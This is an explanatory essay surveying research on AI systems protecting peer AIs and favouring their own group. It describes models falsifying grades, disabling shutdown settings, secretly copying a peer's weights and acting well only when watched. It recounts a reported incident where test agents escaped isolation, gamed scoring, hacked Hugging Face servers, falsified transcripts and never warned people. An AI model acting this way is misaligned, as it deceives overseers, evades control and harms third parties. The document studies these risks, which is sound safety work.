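The supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes six scenarios in which each model works as an assistant at a fictional company alongside a second AI agent, its peer. In two of them, the model grades the peer's financial results or its answers to test questions. The peer has done badly, so an honest grade leads to its shutdown. In a third, the model can also change the setting that controls whether the shutdown happens. In a fourth, the model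 must shut down the peer itself, and the company tells it either that people will review its decisions or that nobody is watching. In the last two, the model clears out a server that holds the peer's parameters, and the researchers check whether it saves the parameters elsewhere.

Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, stressed in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention peer-preservation. Each model read a summary of earlier games in which it and the peer had needed to trust each other, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected even uncooperative peers, but they protected cooperative ones more often.

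A good trust score might have made an honest grader more lenient. The researchers chose games unrelated to the task to make this less likely. Leniency also can't explain why a model would switch off the shutdown setting.

The server scenarios are more ambiguous. The models were told that they could not ask for clarification and did not need permission to complete the task. A careful employee who had to delete an irreplaceable file might well ask first, or make a copy if there was nobody to ask. Being told this is a better excuse when the company just wants the disk cleared than when it says to move only files updated since 2025.

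The wording of a test can strongly affect how models behave. According to Fortune, Google DeepMind researchers suggested that wording explained many earlier findings about models trying to save themselves. But peer-preservation does not depend on one piece of test software, since the follow-up reproduced it in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools programmers use for ordinary work.

### Whether models would do the same for a person

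Another team repeated part of the experiment with five models, running each combination of model, scenario and trust score 50 times. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to more cooperative peers. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team retested Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, they also got different results, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

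The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave them a low score. The four models compared did not protect the AI significantly more or less often than the person. This is evidence against the models having a special loyalty to AI systems over people. They seem to be lenient toward whoever they have worked with, which makes them poor auditors.

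The comparison could have missed a moderate difference. With 50 runs for each kind of colleague, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points if the model protected both about half the time. The model also never had to choose between the two. In a plot against people, protecting the AI plotters would mean harming the people, so a model inclined to protect both would have to choose.

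Misunderstanding explains little of the behaviour in at least one model. The replication team used another AI to classify Kimi K2.5's written reasoning in cases where Kimi had saved the peer's parameters. In 99% of them, Kimi recognised that it was going against its instructions and gave a reason.

Some models, especially the two Claude models, sometimes refused the task openly on the grounds that shutting down the peer was unethical. Open refusal also interferes with human control, but much less than sabotage does. A manager can give the job to someone else if an assistant refuses to grade a colleague, but won't know to do so if the assistant submits a false grade.

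Training may change how a model misbehaves without making it misbehave less often. The team tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three points late in its training. From the first point to the last, the rate at which it copied the peer's parameters fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but the rate at which it behaved well only when it thought someone was watching rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. The total across all four kinds of misbehaviour barely changed. A company that tested only for copying would have concluded that training was reducing misbehaviour. This was one small model, though, and more capable models may respond differently.

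Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce peer-preservation either. When allowed to reason for longer, Gemini 3 Flash protected its peer more often, while Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 did so less often. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally protected peers less, although the decline was uneven. If that holds for other families, peer-preservation could fade as models improve, but that is no reason to think a future superintelligence would be free of it.

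### Following an AI majority

A milder form of partiality is believing other AI systems more readily than people. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When the researchers didn't say who the others were, the models switched from their own answer to the group's 13.3% of the time. Labelling the others as AI assistants raised this to 17.4%, or about one extra mistake in every 25 questions. When the others were labelled as human, the rate was 11.8%, not significantly different from the rate without labels.

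The models may have expected AI assistants to be good at science questions, which would reflect a judgement about competence, not loyalty. But competence can't explain the results when the researchers assigned everyone to a meaningless "Group Blue" or "Group Green". Models gave in to their own group 16.4% of the time and to the other group 4.2% of the time. People do the same to a much greater degree. In a 1990 experiment, they gave in to an obviously wrong answer 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another.

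The models did not treat all AI systems as one group. When all seven of the others were labeled as GPT models, models from other families gave in only 6.9% of the time, about half as often as without labels. This fits Barnett's expectation that future conflicts won't simply divide AI systems from humans. It also suggests that the models' sense of "us" is shallow enough for one sentence in a prompt to change it.

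The effect on dissent is more worrying. People find it much easier to resist a wrong majority if one other person gives the right answer. A correct answer from someone in the majority's own group made no difference to the models. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the one correct participant did not, the models followed the majority even more often, 21.4% of the time on average across the kinds of group. This increase was smallest when the correct outsider was human, but a person who rightly contradicts a group of AI systems still can't count on persuading another AI that is listening.

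Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. They then gave in 6.7% of the time without labels and 8.1% of the time to their own group, a difference that could be due to chance. AI agents usually reason before they act, so the bias may be smaller in practice than in the main figures.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) split 64 AI agents into two groups with no real difference between them. Each agent then divided points between two others, where giving one more meant giving the other less. The agents consistently favoured their own group, but this favouritism disappeared when the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human.

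But the favouritism returned when agents doubted that the others were human. Wang and colleagues think that models have learned a rule about treating people fairly that applies only when a model believes it is dealing with a person. In an automated economy, the rule could often fail to apply. For example, an agent that bargains with another company's purchasing agent may never learn that its success will put someone out of work. Someone could also turn agents against people by deceiving the agents about whom they are dealing with, though the researchers propose defences that reduce this risk.

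The game points and quiz answers show that agents tended to favour their own side. Agents didn't have to give up anything in either experiment, so the results don't show how much they would risk for that side.

### Agents that refused to do harm but stopped reporting it

Rewarding AI systems as a team seems a likely way to make them loyal to one another, if any training could. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in *Avalon-M1*. Copies of the model worked as a small company, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists who shared a message board. Every copy received the same credit for the company's result, whatever it had contributed.

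The researchers then tested versions of the model saved at ten points during training, running each scenario 30 times at each point. In the *takeover* scenario, the agents could remove a human committee's control. In the *whistleblowing* scenario, engineers were under pressure to sign a falsified safety report. In the *cyberattack* scenario, which reconstructs the attack on Hugging Face, agents planted by the researchers pressed the others to join in. Each scenario gave the agents a way to report the problem to people.

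| Scenario | Harmful act | Reported early in training | Lowest rate | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | No agent removed human control | 100% of runs | At most 7% | At most 7% |
| Whistleblowing | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36% | 53% |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined the attack | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |

The takeover scenario involved 2,400 agents over 300 runs. At every stage of training, between 88% and 98% of the agents considered removing human control, but none did. Early in training, at least one agent in every run complained to an independent inspector, and in a fifth of the runs agents also petitioned the committee. From the second test onwards, agents did either of these in at most 7% of runs. If the eight agents in a run decided independently, each had less than a 1% chance of doing either.

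Reporting in the cyberattack scenario fell more gradually, from 77% of runs to 20% and then to almost none. For most of training, at least one agent in nearly every run still thought about alerting people, though hardly any did. In the final version, an agent thought about it in only 70% of runs. The planted agents in the last three tests came from a different version of the model, so those results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

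The whistleblowing results show that a single test can be misleading. The share of engineers who told the regulator fell from 68% to between 36% and 38%, returned to 68%, and then fell to 53%. Someone who tested the model only at the low point would have concluded that training had nearly halved its willingness to report, although the share was back at 68% 20 training steps later. The change over the whole of training was not statistically significant.

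These agents became less willing to involve anyone outside the group, but they did not obviously protect one another, since they openly refused to take part. In the whistleblowing scenario, one told its colleagues, "I'd rather forfeit the bonus than sign off on that." Zarov and colleagues suggest that the agents came to focus on their own group because training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, but they did not test this explanation. They also did not train an otherwise identical model to work alone, so the decline in outside reporting may have nothing to do with team rewards.

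They also draw a parallel with people, who are less likely to help in an emergency when other witnesses are present, because each can leave it to someone else. This would be a serious weakness in an AI ally, even one with no loyalty to the plotters. In the earlier calculation about informers, the chance of exposing a plot depended heavily on how willing each model was to inform, and in two of these three scenarios that willingness almost vanished.

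The perfect record of refusals also calls for some caution. If a behaviour never occurs in 30 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The 2,400 agents were copies of one model facing the same situation, so they provide much less evidence than 2,400 independent decisions would. The model is also much less capable than the best models, and its agents may have treated such a tidy moral dilemma as a test.

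Sharing a reward did not always make the agents reliable partners. In one game, a group hunt would succeed only if six of eight players joined. One agent noted that only four had joined last time, concluded that six were unlikely, and chose the safe option for itself. In another scenario, a crew was running out of breathable gas, and some members had to leave to save the rest. The agents drew lots, but nothing forced the losers to go. In two runs with the final version of the model, the losers and the group each deferred to the other, and nobody went before the gas ran out.

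A plot against people could fail for the same reason. Each system may prefer a successful takeover but join only if it expects enough others to join. Ruthenis thinks superintelligent systems would solve this problem by predicting one another. These agents sometimes failed to solve it even though they shared every parameter and could talk freely.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack is stronger evidence than any staged scenario, because the agents broke into a real company's systems. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The test's developers estimated that 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break in the way the instructions required. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but one found a way to leave a message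 asking for help.

Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined what became a message board. Wijk and colleagues found that over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The attacking agents hoped to learn how the test calculated its scores. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents managed to get access to run their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

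The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought its computers might hold something useful, not out of hostility toward the company or its staff. Much of their effort was based on a mistaken belief that a grader would read the records of their work and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI was not using a grader of that kind. The attack fits Sienicki and Sienicki's point that dangerous behaviour doesn't require hostility better than it fits a story about AI systems turning on people.

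The alliance was also limited, because almost every attacker was a copy of one of two OpenAI models and nearly all of them had the same problem to solve. The incident shows that copies can organise themselves quickly when it benefits them all, but it is little evidence of whether AI systems from rival companies, with conflicting goals, would do the same.

### What the agents did for one another

Much of the cooperation went beyond self-interest. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some passed on their notes before their time ran out. Explicit trades, in which one agent helped another in return for a favour, were rare. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents that used the others' work without contributing.

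Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results might help the rest. One hesitated because it had a lot of time left. After others urged it to go ahead, it decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A third agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and that the information would help hundreds of others.

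These sacrifices were smaller than they sound, because many of the volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their own tasks. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run an ambitious version itself, but cancelled it minutes before finishing because the risk to its own task seemed too high.

Most of the attackers apparently cooperated more because they expected something useful from it than out of group loyalty. An AI classified the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several. By its count, 97 were looking for information about the scoring, 89 for solutions or other agents' work, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or returning a favour. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

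The agents also had trouble trusting one another. Some ignored requests to leave shared equipment alone, and one agent complained that somebody "reckless or malign" had interfered with its work. After another agent accidentally posted under someone else's name, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, which let others check that a message came from the same sender as before. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages between them. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

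Within days, the agents invented a way to establish identity, which supports Finnveden's view that AI systems would find ways to coordinate. But a signature that proves who sent a message doesn't show whether the sender will keep a promise, which was the difficulty Davidson raised about plotters relying on one another.

OpenAI's training may explain part of this behaviour. Axios reports that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes received rewards for it. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that found a request on the message board may therefore have treated it much like an instruction from a manager. If so, the agents were obeying the wrong party, which better training might correct more easily than a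 real preference for other AI systems.

### Refusals, and the failure to warn anyone

In their written reasoning, many agents recognized that they were doing something wrong. They often described the attack as outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but they usually continued anyway. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined.

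Some agents dissented. One recognised that another agent was acting maliciously and decided to take no part in the attack. A second could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risks, although it kept using access it should not have had. In a third case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and first asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the plan because it would have meant manipulating a real person, and the agent that proposed it obeyed.

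The veto shows that one agent with scruples can change what others do. But that agent belonged to a group that was already hacking, and objections like this seldom made much difference. The agents refused to deceive a person directly but kept breaking into people's computers. One possible reason, suggested by Wang and colleagues' experiments, is that models take more care when they can see that a human is involved.

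Wijk and colleagues used an AI to search about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning for any attempt to warn people about the cheating or hacking. In three to six cases, an agent considered telling people, but none did.

One agent didn't report some exposed passwords because it decided that this was not its task. Others saw no way of reaching a person and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. One agent found a private key in the records and called for urgent action on the board, whose users included the agents responsible. Fear and loyalty were not prominent among the reasons for not telling a person.

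This silence therefore doesn't establish that the agents were loyal to each other. They may have kept quiet to protect the others, or because they never thought of reporting as part of their job. A company can address the second possibility by giving agents an easy way to contact a person and rewarding them for using it, which Zarov and colleagues plan to try in training. If agents still kept quiet after that, loyalty or a shared goal would be a more likely explanation.

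The agents apparently made little effort to hide from people. They tried hard to mislead the grader they imagined and to avoid automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare, weak signs that any of them considered how to deceive humans. A group of AI systems consciously plotting against people would presumably have thought about that a great deal.

The attack is hard to reconcile with the cyberattack scenario in the Avalon experiment, where no agent gave in to pressure from its peers. The models were different, and the agents at OpenAI were partway through long, frustrating tasks when they discovered that others were already cheating. They were also taking a test that asked them to hack, so one more break-in may have seemed a smaller step. Whatever the reason, the contrast shows that one model's refusals in a staged scenario are weak evidence of what other models will do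 in a real one.

People could have intervened sooner without any help from the agents. Axios reports that a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an improvised message board about a month before a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. They might have responded the same way to a warning from an agent.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts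 while testing ways to mislead the grader. The finding that no agent warned a human therefore rests partly on a model's account of what copies of itself had done.
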